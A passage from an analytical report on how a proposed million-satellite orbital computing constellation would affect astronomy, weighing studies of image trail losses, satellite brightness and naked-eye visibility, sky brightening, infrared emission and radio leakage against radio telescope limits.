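| Average loss in twilight images | 6.9% |
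| Loss exceeded by the worst 1% of images | 47% |
| Largest loss in any image | 96% |

These results support both corrections to Hainaut's model. In his model, trails cross most of the sky for most of the night, whereas in Jangid and colleagues' model, four out of five images have no trails. But their twilight images contain more trails than his model predicts. Hainaut's model gives 12 to 31 trails in a 15-second Rubin exposure early in the night, or about twice as many in 30 seconds. Jangid and colleagues found a median of about 100 in twilight images and a mean of nearly 300, with several thousand in the worst images.

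About a quarter of Rubin's planned images fall in what they counted as twilight. Losing 6.9% of those images' data would mean losing about 1.7% of everything the telescope records, plus a smaller amount from the rest of the night. That average would be acceptable by Hainaut's standard, but it would understate the harm to projects that depend on twilight, where so much of the loss would fall.

The two simulations differ on one point, the effect of the seasons. Boley and colleagues expect the terminator satellites to do the most harm in winter, but Jangid and colleagues found the fewest of them over Rubin in July, during the southern winter. The geometry supports Boley and colleagues' expectation. At Rubin's latitude, the Sun reaches 21 degrees below the horizon at about 6:45 p.m. local solar time in June, when the rings are still high, but not until about 9 p.m. in December, when they have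 mostly set. The seasonal pattern in the Rubin simulation should be checked before astronomers use it to plan observations.

### What a lost strip costs

A trail that is a minor problem for one project can ruin another. In a survey that counts distant galaxies, the number found depends on how much sky is imaged. If trails spoil 5.9% of each image, the astronomers lose about 5.9% of their galaxies and can make up the number with about 6% more observing time. If trails spoil 16%, they need 19% more time.

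Extra time does not fix every error. Some trails are too faint for software to recognize but still add light to the images of galaxies they cross. Jangid and colleagues warn that this could distort measurements of faint objects in a way that is very hard to correct. In a survey that averages millions of galaxies to detect a slight effect, these small distortions may do more harm than the obvious streaks, which astronomers can exclude.

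For an astronomer observing one particular object, the damage depends on where the trail falls. A trail at the edge of the image may do no harm or only make it harder to measure the brightness of the surrounding sky, but one across the object can spoil the whole exposure. Based on Hainaut's figures, the chance of a direct hit on a small object is about 1 in 17 overhead, 1 in 7 at 30 degrees and 1 in 4 at the peak.

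If a trail hides a galaxy, Rubin can photograph it again another night, but a flare on a star may last only about an hour, and Rubin may photograph it just once. Jangid and colleagues point out that if a trail hides such an event, no one will know to look for it with another telescope. They add that bad weather and other interruptions generally cause more of these misses than trails do.

Asteroid searches are more vulnerable because they need several successful observations of the same object. According to Jangid and colleagues, it typically takes six to discover a new one. If each observation had an independent 6.9% chance of being spoiled, all six would succeed only about 65% of the time:

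0.931⁶ ≈ 0.65

The actual loss of discoveries should be smaller than 35%, since a survey often gets more than six chances to observe an asteroid. But an asteroid approaching from the Sun's side of the sky may be visible for only a few evenings, which leaves few extra chances.

### What observatories can recover

ESO's warning that the trails would outrun mitigation is too pessimistic for the middle of the night and close to right for twilight.

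Astronomers most often deal with trails by masking them. Rubin's software looks for straight streaks and flags them, both when it combines images of the same area and when it compares new images with old ones to find changes. This stops a satellite from being mistaken for a new star or asteroid. Masking doesn't recover what was behind the trail, so the losses Hainaut reports would remain even with perfect masking.

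Shorter exposures help more. The loss is proportional to exposure time, so splitting a 300-second exposure into five of 60 seconds cuts the loss in each from 5.9% to 1.2%. When astronomers combine the five, a spot that a trail crossed in one exposure still has good measurements from the other four. Hainaut described 300 seconds as a typical combined exposure, so some FORS2 programs may already split their exposures this way and would lose less than his figures suggest.

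The drawback is the time a camera needs to read out each image. If that takes 30 seconds, the four extra readouts add two minutes to a five-minute observation, a far greater loss than the trails caused. Rubin would gain less because it already takes short exposures.

Astronomers can also try to avoid the satellites. Jangid and colleagues say that waiting for each satellite to pass works only if there are at most a few thousand bright ones. They consider it more promising to avoid the whole region of sky where satellites are sunlit, by pointing east after sunset and west before sunrise. They have not simulated a schedule designed to do this, but they compared two existing versions of Rubin's schedule and found average twilight losses of 7.7% and 6.9%. They attribute the general improvement to fewer observations, not better timing.

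Whether astronomers can avoid the satellites also depends on how closely SpaceX aligns the rings. Boley and colleagues found that if all the orbits line up closely with the terminator, the satellites form distinct bands with usable sky between them. If the orbits vary by as much as 10 degrees to either side, satellites cover most of the sky whenever the rings are up, and pointing telescopes elsewhere is no longer practical. They based that range on the tolerances in companies' filings. A stricter tolerance would help astronomers even if the number of satellites stayed the same, although other companies' rings could fill the gaps.

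Observatories could avoid satellite trails most reliably by reserving their most sensitive work for the middle of the night, when the Sun is more than 42 degrees below the horizon. But those hours are already in demand, and moonlight makes many of them unsuitable for observing faint objects. Some projects also cannot move to those hours. Astronomers who search for asteroids near the Sun have to look toward it in twilight, and a schedule designed to avoid satellites would rule out that direction at that time.

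## How bright would the satellites look, to telescopes and to the eye?

A camera such as FORS2 loses about as much of its image to a faint trail as to a bright one. Brightness matters far more to the Rubin Observatory and to anyone looking up without a telescope, and it is the main unknown in the dispute. Astronomers can calculate the number of trails from the orbits SpaceX has published, but each trail's brightness depends on the shape, coatings and orientation of a satellite that SpaceX is still designing. Astronomers have modeled the satellites with magnitudes at 550 km ranging from 7 to about −0.5, a thousandfold difference in brightness.

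### The magnitude 7 limit

The limit came out of a 2020 conference between astronomers and the satellite industry, and the IAU later endorsed it. Satellites up to 550 km should look fainter than magnitude 7. For a satellite at a greater height *h*, the limit is

7 + 2.5 log₁₀(*h* / 550 km)

At 1,000 km, the formula gives a limit of 7 + 2.5 × 0.26, or 7.65. The limit gets stricter with height because higher satellites cross the sky more slowly, so their light stays longer on each camera pixel. A satellite moved to twice the height looks a quarter as bright but moves about half as fast, so each pixel in its trail collects about half as much light. The formula keeps the allowed light per pixel the same at every height.

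A given design therefore meets the limit more easily in a higher orbit, as the table shows for a satellite directly overhead.

| 550 km magnitude | Magnitude at 700 km | Magnitude at 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Limit at that height | 7.3 | 7.65 |

The magnitude 7 limit is meant to keep satellites invisible to the naked eye and to protect the Rubin Observatory's camera. Hainaut calls it "a welcome coincidence" that both aims lead to the same number. In its March reply to SpaceX, the American Astronomical Society (2026) said that a modest number of satellites at magnitude 7 is unlikely to do irreparable damage, but that this level should not be read as safe for a million.

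### What a bright trail does to Rubin's camera

Rubin's camera has 189 detector chips, arranged in 21 square groups of nine called rafts. Light that falls on a pixel frees electrons, which the pixel stores until the exposure ends. Each pixel can hold about 130,000 electrons. If a satellite's trail frees more than that, the pixel saturates and the excess electrons spill into neighboring pixels, so the trail spoils a wider strip of the image.

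Cross-talk can spoil pixels that the trail never touched. The electronics that read out the chips are packed so closely that a strong signal in one channel leaks into others. This produces ghosts, which are fainter copies of the trail that run parallel to it, on the same chip and on others in the same raft. According to the AAS, ghosts can ruin an area more than ten times that of the trail.

Hainaut calculated what a million satellites would cost Rubin in a 15-second exposure early in the night.

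| 550 km magnitude | Loss overhead | Loss at 30 degrees, toward the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 39% | 162% |
| 5 | 1,160% | 1,950% |

A loss above 100% means that trails spoil the average pixel more than once. On these figures, making the satellites one magnitude brighter would turn a nuisance into what Hainaut calls a "devastating" effect. At magnitude 5, Rubin would lose most of its observations at that time of night.

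For the last two rows, the model evidently makes the severe assumption that each trail above a brightness threshold counts as one whole lost image. At magnitude 5, 11.6 trails cross an overhead exposure, and the listed loss is also 11.6 images' worth of pixels. At magnitude 6, only about one overhead trail in 30 is bright enough to count. If those trails fall at random, about 32% of overhead images and 80% of those at 30 degrees would contain at least one.

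Trails of magnitude 5 or 6 should do much less damage than that. A straight trail crosses roughly a quarter to a third of the rafts, and its ghosts stay within them. Jangid and colleagues put the camera's saturation threshold at about magnitude 2, 100 times as bright as magnitude 7. Their formulas give only a few thousand electrons per pixel for the trail of a magnitude 7 satellite 1,000 km away. Magnitude 7 is therefore better understood as the point where ghosts become troublesome, and saturation starts four or five magnitudes brighter.

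A fairer estimate for satellites at magnitude 5 would start with Hainaut's losses at magnitude 7 and add ghosts ten times the area of each trail. The losses would then be about 12% directly overhead and 32% at 30 degrees, which is serious but far from total.

Jangid and colleagues may have underestimated the losses. They removed a wide strip around each trail but made no allowance for ghosts elsewhere on the raft. They did count as lost every chip crossed by a satellite brighter than magnitude 2, because a few extremely bright streaks have already made whole chips unusable in early Rubin images.

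### How SpaceX plans to darken the satellites

In its March filing, SpaceX called brightness mitigation a "core design criterion" and gave magnitude 7 as its target. It said it was testing ways to shade the satellite's body, radiators and solar arrays or tilt them away from the ground, and refining computer models of how each surface reflects light. The AAS replied that SpaceX had neither published the results of those models nor said it would, so outsiders cannot check them.

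An operator can make a satellite look darker from the ground by making its surfaces more mirror-like, provided the reflected beam misses the Earth. A matte surface scatters sunlight in all directions, including toward the ground, while a mirror reflects nearly all of it in one direction. SpaceX uses a reflective film for this purpose on the Earth-facing side of its Starlink satellites. According to SpaceX figures cited by Hainaut, the film's reflected beam is 10 million times as strong as the light it scatters, compared with 100,000 times for an earlier version.

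The solar arrays need no film to avoid glints, the brief flashes that occur when a mirror-like surface catches the Sun. A flat panel that squarely faces the Sun reflects sunlight straight back toward it. The Earth cannot be in the path of that reflection, because it would have blocked the incoming sunlight. The panel still scatters some light, but someone on the ground below a satellite near the terminator sees its panels almost edge-on or from behind. SatNews reports that the radiators are also vertical, so someone directly underneath would see them edge-on too.

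Hainaut accepts much of this. In *The growing number of satellites in orbit could soon make telescopes obsolete* (Pultarova, 2026), he said that SpaceX appeared to have optimized the design to limit its effect on the ground. He said the reflective surfaces tilt away from the Earth and the satellite is "very narrow, pointing to Earth with its small end". He expected it to be about as visible as a Starlink satellite. In his paper, he is more guarded about whether such large satellites can be as faint as magnitude 7.

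### What measurements of today's satellites show

Matching Starlink's brightness would not be enough because, as the AAS pointed out in its reply, most Starlink satellites are brighter than the limit. The AAS called it "disingenuous" of SpaceX to suggest that it could easily do better with much larger satellites. It also accused SpaceX of claiming to have already reached magnitude 7. SpaceX's discussion of optical astronomy instead describes magnitude 7 as a goal, although it also refers to a "successful" magnitude 7 framework.

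The AAS is right about how satellite companies have performed so far. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy 2026) gives magnitudes of 6 to 7.5 for Starlink's V2 Mini satellites. Other companies do no better. *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's internet satellites have an average magnitude of 6.43 at their working height of 630 km, which is brighter than the limit of 7.15 for that height. In October, *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (2026) compared measured brightnesses with the height-adjusted limit and found that megaconstellations systematically fail to meet it.

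Darkening can also wear off. *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites* (2026) analyzed more than 300,000 measurements of 34 VisorSats, early Starlink satellites with sunshades. The satellites brightened by 0.12 magnitudes a year between 2021 and 2026, or about 70% over five years. Starmind satellites should last about five years, so SpaceX may have to make them much fainter than the brightness limit at launch to keep them within it. Newer designs may not follow the same trend, as the increase in the later V1.5 satellites was smaller and not statistically significant.

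Nobody has measured the brightness of a Starmind satellite, because SpaceX does not plan to fly prototypes until early 2027. The simplest way to estimate it is to scale up from Starlink. Marcy scaled by area, starting from the V2 Mini's 105 square meters of solar panel, but did so for hypothetical data centers 4 km wide. The resulting estimate of magnitude −5 to −7, brighter than Venus, does not apply to SpaceX's 70-meter design.

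The same method is more useful when applied to Starmind's actual size. Boley and colleagues report that SpaceX told the FCC in May that each satellite would have a cross-section of about 800 square meters. That is 7.6 times the V2 Mini's panel area, which would make each satellite 2.2 magnitudes brighter, or roughly magnitude 4 to 5 at Starlink's height. In September, SpaceX raised the possibility of 1,500 square meters, which would make each satellite another 0.7 magnitudes brighter.

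If SpaceX darkens each square meter of Starmind only as well as it has darkened Starlink, it will miss its brightness target by two or three magnitudes. To match Starlink, as Hainaut expects, it would have to make each square meter about eight times darker. The edge-on design could provide much of that reduction. AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird phone satellites, by contrast, have a 223-square-meter antenna that faces the ground, and Hainaut cites measurements that put their 550 km magnitude at about 3.1.

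### Why two simulations predict much brighter satellites

Jangid and colleagues modeled satellites with a body, solar array and radiators, and calculated how bright each would look when it crossed Rubin's field of view. The satellites were typically about magnitude 6, with glints at magnitude 2 to 4. About 84% of their trails were brighter than magnitude 7. Over a year, more than 229,000 trails were brighter than magnitude 2, an average of over 600 a day.

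Most of the glints result from Jangid and colleagues' assumption that the solar array is tilted 20 degrees away from the Sun, toward the Earth. They describe some off-pointing as common practice, because an operator can fit a slightly oversized array and turn it closer to the Sun as the panels age. But a 20-degree tilt turns the reflected beam by 40 degrees, far enough to reach the ground.

SpaceX could tilt the array away from the Earth instead. Either tilt reduces power by 6%, but a flat panel produces glints only when tilted toward the Earth. Glints would still occur, because a structure 70 meters across bends and no panel is perfectly flat, but tilting away would largely avoid the bright peak in the simulation.

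The peak at magnitude 6 would be harder to remove, since it comes mainly from light that the surfaces scatter widely. The model may overestimate this brightness too. It assumes a 400-kilowatt array of about 1,700 square meters, which is close to the larger size SpaceX mentioned in September but about twice the May figure. It also assumes white radiators that reflect 90% of the light that strikes them.

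Boley and colleagues treated each satellite as a matte ball with a cross-section of 800 square meters that reflects 20% of the sunlight, rather than modeling a particular design. By their formula, the ball would have a magnitude of −0.5 when half lit and 550 km away. They chose it as a reference because it had matched the average brightness of early Starlink satellites, and they expect any serious darkening to make satellites fainter than this. To reach magnitude 7, SpaceX would have to make its satellites 1,000 times fainter than the ball.

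They write that their range of magnitudes roughly matches that of Jangid and colleagues, but their satellites are typically much brighter. More than half of the visible ones are brighter than magnitude 3, compared with a typical magnitude of 6 in the other simulation. The ball model is best read as a warning of what would happen if SpaceX did nothing.

A 550 km magnitude of about 5 is a reasonable guess for the first Starmind satellites. It fits both the scaling from Starlink and the main peak in Jangid and colleagues' simulation. Magnitude 7 is physically possible, but no operator has achieved it consistently, even with much smaller satellites.

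### Would everyone's night sky change?

In July, ESO said that Starmind would "significantly alter the appearance of the sky", and after the approval Kaufer said it would do so for everyone on the planet. Whether that is true depends almost entirely on how bright the satellites would look.

Assuming the satellites have a magnitude of 5 at 550 km, Hainaut found that 1,867 would be brighter than magnitude 7 about an hour into full darkness, and 247 would be brighter than magnitude 5. From this case, he concluded that thousands of satellites would be visible to the naked eye, comparable to the number of visible stars.

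If the satellites had a magnitude of 7, hardly any would be visible to the naked eye. The brightest satellite in that version of his model appears at magnitude 6.3, and only satellites below 550 km can appear brighter than magnitude 7. Nearly all of Starmind would fly in the upper shells, which start at 686 km. A satellite there would appear no brighter than magnitude 7.5, so those shells would remain invisible to the naked eye even if SpaceX missed its target by almost half a magnitude.

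Few people ever see stars as faint as magnitude 7, so the count of 1,867 applies only to the darkest places. Magnitude 5 is a better guide for a moderately light-polluted sky, such as over an ordinary town, where an observer can see about 500 stars. In Hainaut's magnitude 5 case, the observer would also see about 250 moving satellites.

Dusk would be worse, especially in winter, when the rings of terminator satellites stand high in the sky. Boley and colleagues calculated that 98,000 satellites would be brighter than magnitude 5 at 6 p.m. in midwinter at 30 degrees latitude. Of these, 5,100 would be brighter than magnitude 0, which at most one star reaches. Both figures assume the undarkened ball and a constellation of nearly 1.2 million satellites.

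Their results also show that if SpaceX made every satellite 100 times fainter than the ball, the 5,100 that would otherwise be brighter than magnitude 0 would still be brighter than magnitude 5. That is ten times the number of stars that bright, though some twilight remains at that hour and would hide the faintest satellites. Satellites dimmed this much would have a 550 km magnitude of about 4.5, close to what scaling from Starlink suggests.

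What people would see would also depend on their latitude. The satellites in 30-degree orbits would cover large parts of the sky in the tropics and subtropics, but at 50 degrees latitude they would never rise more than about 10 degrees above the horizon. People in London or Vancouver would mainly see the rings, in the hours around dusk or dawn in winter. Beyond 60 degrees latitude, part of a ring would stay in view all night in winter.

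ESO's claim about everyone on the planet is therefore fair if the satellites are near magnitude 5, though people would see the change mainly at certain hours and in certain seasons. The AAS went further, saying that casual observers would see tens of thousands of moving objects "for much of the night". Its simulations show tens of thousands of sunlit satellites above the horizon, but a sunlit satellite can still be too faint to see. In the orbits the FCC authorized, the Earth's shadow would also leave most of the sky free of sunlit satellites for more than half of the dark hours in winter and around the equinoxes.

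Even if SpaceX reached its target, some satellites would be brighter. The target covers "operational brightness", but Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the satellites, or 70,000 in a full constellation, would be traveling to or from their working orbits at any time. Many of these would be lower and not yet in their darkest orientation. Amazon's satellites average magnitude 6.10 on the way up, somewhat brighter than at their working height. A satellite that fails and starts to tumble could also flash brightly as its panels catch the Sun, and its operator could not prevent this.

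### How much would the sky itself brighten?

Satellites can also brighten the sky background in two ways. Scattered light comes from satellites anywhere above the horizon and reaches the telescope after bouncing off air molecules and dust, much as moonlight does. Diffuse light comes directly from satellites in the telescope's view that are too faint or too fast for the instrument to record as separate trails. Large cameras record nearly every satellite as a trail, so diffuse light mainly affects all-sky cameras, the naked eye and spectrographs. Spectrographs spread light into its colors, so an object must be brighter for them to detect it.

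Hainaut calculated scattered light with a method other astronomers had developed for moonlight. He tested it on the full Moon and on the stars, whose scattered light adds 4 to 6% to a dark sky. Starmind would add far less if its satellites met the magnitude 7 target.

| 550 km magnitude | Scattered light added to a dark sky | Diffuse light added to a dark sky |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1–0.2% | 0.6–1.5% |
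| 6 | 0.3–0.4% | 1.5–3.8% |
| 5 | 0.7–0.9% | 3.7–9.5% |

The best observatory sites try to keep all light pollution below 1%, and the IAU's general limit is 10%. For faint objects, exposure time rises in proportion to the background, so an extra 1.5% of light means about 1.5% more observing time. If the satellites are at magnitude 7, their effect on the background is minor compared with that of their trails. At magnitude 5, some spectrographs would need almost 10% more observing time in the worst direction.

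Jangid and colleagues got a very different result, finding that Starmind would brighten the sky by more than 1,000% near twilight on moonless nights in three of Rubin's six color filters. Brighter satellites, and more of them in the twilight sky, explain part of the difference, but scattering alone can't produce such a figure at the satellites' typical brightness. Together, 100,000 satellites of magnitude 6 would give about 1/300 as much light as a full Moon. In Hainaut's test, the full Moon made the sky overhead about 39 times as bright, so the satellites would add roughly 13% by scattering.

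A whole hemisphere of natural dark sky gives about as much light as 100,000 stars of magnitude 6, so direct light from that many equally bright satellites would double the total, and glints and crowding would push it much higher in places. The 1,000% figure is therefore probably mostly direct light. In Rubin's images, that light would fall in the trails, which astronomers have already counted as lost. The 13% figure is the better guide to the background between the trails, and even that would briefly exceed the IAU's limit.

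### The heat that darkening can't hide

Tilted panels and reflective film don't reduce the infrared light that the satellites must emit to stay cool. The AAS told the FCC that it is "physically impossible" to make hot objects faint at these wavelengths. SpaceX acknowledged that infrared telescopes can detect the heat and that no widely accepted limits exist. It offered to develop limits with the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US astronomy.

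A radiator at 50°C shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, within a range that telescopes on the ground can observe. Even with only a tenth of its 110 square meters of radiator facing a telescope 1,000 km away, the satellite would look about as bright at 10 micrometers as Betelgeuse, one of the brightest stars at that wavelength.

A satellite in the Earth's shadow is dark to the eye but still warm, so infrared astronomers could not avoid the trails by working in the middle of the night, as others could. The air and the telescope also glow at infrared wavelengths, so these astronomers already take many very short exposures and subtract the background, and they could discard the exposures that a satellite crosses. The AAS's warning that such observations would become "nearly impossible" goes beyond the evidence it gave, since neither it nor SpaceX has published an estimate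 of how many exposures would be lost.

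## Would the satellites interfere with radio telescopes?

The satellites would probably interfere with radio telescopes, though more through their electronics than their transmitters. Starmind satellites will send nearly all their data by laser and use radio only as a backup. But their computers and power equipment leak radio noise, and a full constellation would put tens of thousands of satellites above a telescope's horizon at once. Radio astronomers have measured this leakage from Starlink satellites, and one team has calculated what similar leakage from Starmind would do. ESO's 2026 study did not model radio effects, and ESO took its warning about them from the AAS.

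### How a satellite disturbs a radio telescope

Radio telescopes passively collect natural radio waves so faint that astronomers measure them in janskys, a unit of 10⁻²⁶ watts per square meter per hertz of bandwidth. Signals from many cosmic sources are a few janskys or weaker.

A satellite interferes most when it transmits straight into a telescope that is pointing at it. In *SNIFFLES I*, a survey of satellite signals, Indermuehle and Lourenço (2026) describe signals of more than a million janskys that overload the receiver. Astronomers then lose everything the receiver was recording, not just the satellite's own channel. Such alignments are brief and fairly rare. In *Towards Genuine Coexistence*, Indermuehle, McCallum and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 10,000 satellites from a fleet of 300,000 would be above the horizon, but on average only 0.2 would be in the main beam of a 12-meter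 dish observing at 3 GHz.

Signals from the other satellites still reach the receiver through side lobes, which are directions outside an antenna's main beam where it still transmits or receives weakly. Every antenna has them, so a satellite sends a little power to the sides and a telescope picks up a little from everywhere above the horizon. Each satellite's contribution is tiny, but the telescope receives all of them at once, wherever it points.

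Satellites also emit radio waves unintentionally, and these enter a telescope the same way as transmitted signals. Power converters, computer clocks and network equipment all radiate a little, in roughly every direction. An operator can steer a radio beam away from an observatory or switch it off, but a computer emits radio waves whenever it is running.

Observatories avoid most ground-based noise by building in remote places. That doesn't help against satellites overhead, which is why BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Why satellite constellations are bad news for the search for alien life* (2026) calls constellations a much greater problem than the interference astronomers are used to.

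### Why protected bands don't stop the leakage

Governments divide the radio spectrum through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose Radio Regulations have the force of a treaty. The regulations give radio astronomy a few narrow bands, mostly around frequencies at which common atoms and molecules radiate. For example, the band from 1,400 to 1,427 MHz includes a frequency at which hydrogen radiates. The regulations prohibit all emissions in that band and in another from 2,690 to 2,700 MHz.

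These bands are a small part of what astronomers use. In Australia, radio astronomy has primary rights to 210 MHz of the 13,000 MHz between 1 and 14 GHz, or 1.6%. The expansion of the universe also shifts the signal from distant hydrogen to lower frequencies, outside its protected band. Astronomers therefore do much of their work in spectrum allocated to other users, wherever it is quiet.

Leakage can enter even the protected bands because the treaty defines an emission as radiation from a radio transmitting station, and noise from a power converter doesn't clearly qualify. Indermuehle and Lourenço argue that the treaty covers this noise anyway, since governments must prevent harmful interference from "electrical apparatus or installations of any kind", which they read as including data centers in space. They acknowledge that other readings are legitimate.

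Even if that is right, regulators have no agreed way to measure leakage from a satellite in orbit, no numerical limits and no clear means of enforcement. Electrical equipment on the ground must meet interference standards, but no mandatory standards exist for space. In Telecompaper's *Satellite interference threatens radio astronomy and GPS accuracy*, Steven Tingay, who heads the Curtin Institute of Radio Astronomy in Australia, makes the same complaint about the rules. According to the *Quiet Skies Report* (2025), a primer on protecting radio astronomy, governments agreed in 2023 to study the combined interference from satellite constellations.

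### What Starmind may transmit

SpaceX told the FCC that it would use Starmind's backup radio links "temporarily and sporadically" to repair a satellite's laser connections. Its experience with Starlink makes this credible. Indermuehle and colleagues cite 2024 figures showing that more than 9,000 laser terminals were in orbit and that their links worked 99% of the time.

CircleID reports that SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators that use the same frequencies, but mentions no such duty toward radio observatories. SpaceX must also stop any transmission that causes interference. That rule could help an observatory that traced interference to a Starmind transmitter, but it would not help against leakage, which is not a transmission.

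The American Astronomical Society (AAS) and SpaceX also disagreed about harmonics, weaker copies of a signal at whole-number multiples of its frequency. The fifth harmonic of Starmind's 18.8 to 19.3 GHz downlink would fall between 94 and 96.5 GHz, within the range of the ALMA radio array in Chile. SpaceX said it would filter out harmonics, and that total harmonic emissions would not grow with the number of satellites because the satellites would use radio links only when their lasers fail. The AAS replied that SpaceX had not said how often, for how long or on how many satellites at once it would use the radio links.

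A larger constellation will also have more laser failures, which SpaceX's argument doesn't account for. If one satellite in a thousand needed its radio at any moment, 1,000 satellites in a full Starmind constellation would be transmitting, about 35 to 70 of them above any one telescope's horizon. That is far fewer than the several hundred Starlink and other satellites in view today, so harmonics are probably a minor concern compared with leakage.

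The lasers do not remove all of Starmind's radio traffic, because Starlink satellites relay its results to the ground by radio. The FCC has allowed SpaceX to use 71 to 76 GHz for this on 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites. Indermuehle and colleagues warn that heavier use of such high frequencies could affect telescopes that observe millimeter waves, such as ALMA. The ITU is still studying the question.

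### What astronomers have measured from Starlink

The best-known measurements come from LOFAR, a network of low-frequency antennas centered in the Netherlands. In 2023, Federico Di Vruno and colleagues used it to observe 68 Starlink satellites between 110 and 188 MHz and detected leakage from 47 of them. Broadband noise ranged from 0.1 to 10 janskys, and narrow lines ranged from 10 to 500. Some lines fell at multiples of 25 MHz, so they may come from a 25 MHz clock on board. None of the leakage resembled a signal that Starlink is licensed to send.

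A second LOFAR study, by Cees Bassa and colleagues in 2024, found bright emission from second-generation Starlink satellites and about a tenfold difference in leakage between generations, so newer satellites are not necessarily quieter.

These frequencies matter especially to SKA-Low, a very large radio telescope under construction in Western Australia. Arrays of its kind observe at roughly 50 to 350 MHz, where astronomers hope to detect hydrogen from the time of the first stars. *太空衛星數量將暴增八倍 電磁波干擾恐癱瘓天文與GPS* (林, 2026) reports that in 2024 measurements in Western Australia, Starlink leakage between 70 and 300 MHz exceeded ITU limits 50 to 70% of the time, compared with an acceptable 2%. The article doesn't name the instrument or the number of satellites, so its figure deserves less weight than the LOFAR results.

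Work in 2026 with EDA2, a test array at the SKA-Low site, found that radio leakage from Starlink's direct-to-phone satellites varied widely between satellites and was stronger in the Earth's shadow than in sunlight. This suggests that leakage depends on how a satellite's power system is running as well as on how SpaceX built the satellite.

Indermuehle and Lourenço extended the search to higher frequencies. They tracked satellites from four constellations with the 22-meter Mopra telescope in New South Wales, making 4,629 observations between 1 and 26 GHz. They detected 2,345 signals at more than 300 frequencies, including intended transmissions, harmonics and leakage. One line at 2,700 MHz, at the edge of a band where the treaty prohibits all emissions, appeared in 77% of observations of one version of Starlink's V2 Mini. In some cases, the satellite's operator had already found the same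 leakage in its own laboratory tests.

### How the noise adds up

Noise from different satellites is unrelated, so a telescope receives the sum of their powers. If each satellite leaks a power *P* per hertz equally in all directions, the total reaching the telescope is

*S* = Σ *P* / (4π*d*²)

where *d* is the distance to each satellite and the sum covers every satellite above the horizon.

If a million satellites orbited 700 km up, spread evenly around the globe, about 49,500 would be above the horizon. A satellite on the horizon would be about 3,070 km away and deliver a nineteenth as much noise as one directly overhead. The average satellite in view would deliver about a sixth as much as one overhead. Together they would produce as much noise as 8,000 satellites directly overhead. That would be about 75 times the total from today's mostly Starlink fleet if every satellite leaked equally.

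How much interference a telescope can tolerate depends on the kind of observation. A single dish averages its signal for a long time to detect faint sources. Under ITU recommendations, interference may change the noise fluctuations that remain after 2,000 seconds of averaging by no more than 10%. Telescopes far apart can tolerate about 10,000 times as much interference when they observe together using very long baseline interferometry (VLBI), because astronomers compare the telescopes' signals and interference that doesn't match between sites largely drops out. The VLBI limit is 1% of the receiver's own noise.

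At 2.7 GHz, these limits are about 20 janskys for a single dish and 320,000 for VLBI. Indermuehle and colleagues based their estimate of Starmind's leakage on the faintest level their survey could detect from a V2 Mini. One satellite leaking that much from 700 km overhead would deliver about 20 janskys, enough to reach the single-dish limit if the noise filled the observing band. The full constellation would deliver about 160,000 janskys, which is 8,000 times the single-dish limit but half the VLBI limit.

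### A calculation for Starmind itself

Indermuehle and colleagues simulated the constellation in more detail for Australian telescopes. They modeled one fleet of 210,000 satellites between 600 and 800 km and another of a million between 500 and 2,000 km, all in terminator orbits. They counted data as lost whenever the total noise exceeded the relevant limit.

| Type of observation | Loss with 210,000 satellites | Loss with 1,000,000 satellites |
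|---|---|---|
| Single dish | 40–60% | 65–80% |
| VLBI, if leakage is broadband | About 9% or less | 1% at 8.6 GHz, rising to 16% at 5.2 GHz and 22% at 3.3 GHz |
| VLBI, if leakage is in narrow lines | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The VLBI figures for a million satellites are for Hobart, Tasmania, the worst affected of the three sites modeled. The last row is much better because VLBI receivers for this work record channels 32 MHz wide, and averaging a line a few kilohertz wide over such a channel makes it about 6,000 times weaker.

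Indermuehle and colleagues call Starmind "a certain threat" to single-dish radio astronomy. That is fair by the ITU's standard, but the percentages don't mean a dish would be useless for most of the day. Today's satellites already exceed the single-dish limit over the whole sky at the frequencies where they leak most, but astronomers can still observe bright sources at those frequencies and fainter ones at quieter frequencies. Starmind would leave them fewer quiet frequencies, and possibly none if its leakage is broadband.

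Two earlier estimates also suggest that a million satellites would be far too many to meet the single-dish standard unless each emits much less radio noise than those now in orbit. Di Vruno's team calculated that about 4,400 satellites would exceed the ITU's threshold at 150 MHz, and Gregory Hellbourg estimated that about 30,000 would exceed it at 1,400 MHz.

The modeled orbits differ from those in the license, which probably makes the single-dish figures too low. Radio telescopes work day and night, but satellites in terminator orbits up to 1,002 km are above the horizon only when the Sun is no more than about 30 degrees above or below it. At the equinoxes, they would be above the horizon at Australia's Parkes telescope for about 10 hours in every 24, and the telescope would be free of their noise for the rest of the day.

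But the half of Starmind's satellites in 30-degree orbits would pass over at all hours, most densely near 30 degrees north and south. Parkes and Ceduna, two of the worst-affected dishes, are at 33 and 32 degrees south, and the Very Large Array in New Mexico is at 34 degrees north. These telescopes would lose the quiet hours they would have if all the satellites were in terminator orbits. LOFAR is far enough north that satellites in the 30-degree orbits would stay near or below its horizon.

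SpaceX's proposed layout puts about 245,000 satellites, a quarter of Starmind, in terminator orbits between 707 and 744 km. That is close to the smaller fleet in the simulation, so by that calculation these satellites alone could spoil about half of the most sensitive single-dish observations.

Some news reports have also warned that satellite noise could cripple GPS, which depends on VLBI measurements of the Earth's rotation. That warning mainly concerns harmonics from Starlink's direct-to-phone transmitters, which already exceed the VLBI limit at 5.24 GHz in 68% of the sky and time that Indermuehle and colleagues examined. Starmind satellites have no such transmitters. Their effect on VLBI could range from negligible to serious, depending on how their electronics leak radio noise.

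### What 120 kilowatts of computing might leak

No one has measured radio leakage from a satellite with this much computing power. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) lists unintended radio emission among the problems of a 100-kilowatt orbital data center, but illustrates it with LOFAR observations of three Starlink satellites.

Electrical power alone is a poor guide to leakage, because a well-shielded large computer can leak less than a badly shielded small one, but it allows a rough estimate. The V2 Mini's 105 square meters of solar panel should generate roughly 30 to 40 kilowatts in full sunlight, so Starmind's 250-kilowatt array would be six to nine times as powerful. If leakage rose by the same factor and was broadband, the sum above would exceed the VLBI limit at 2.7 GHz by three to five times.

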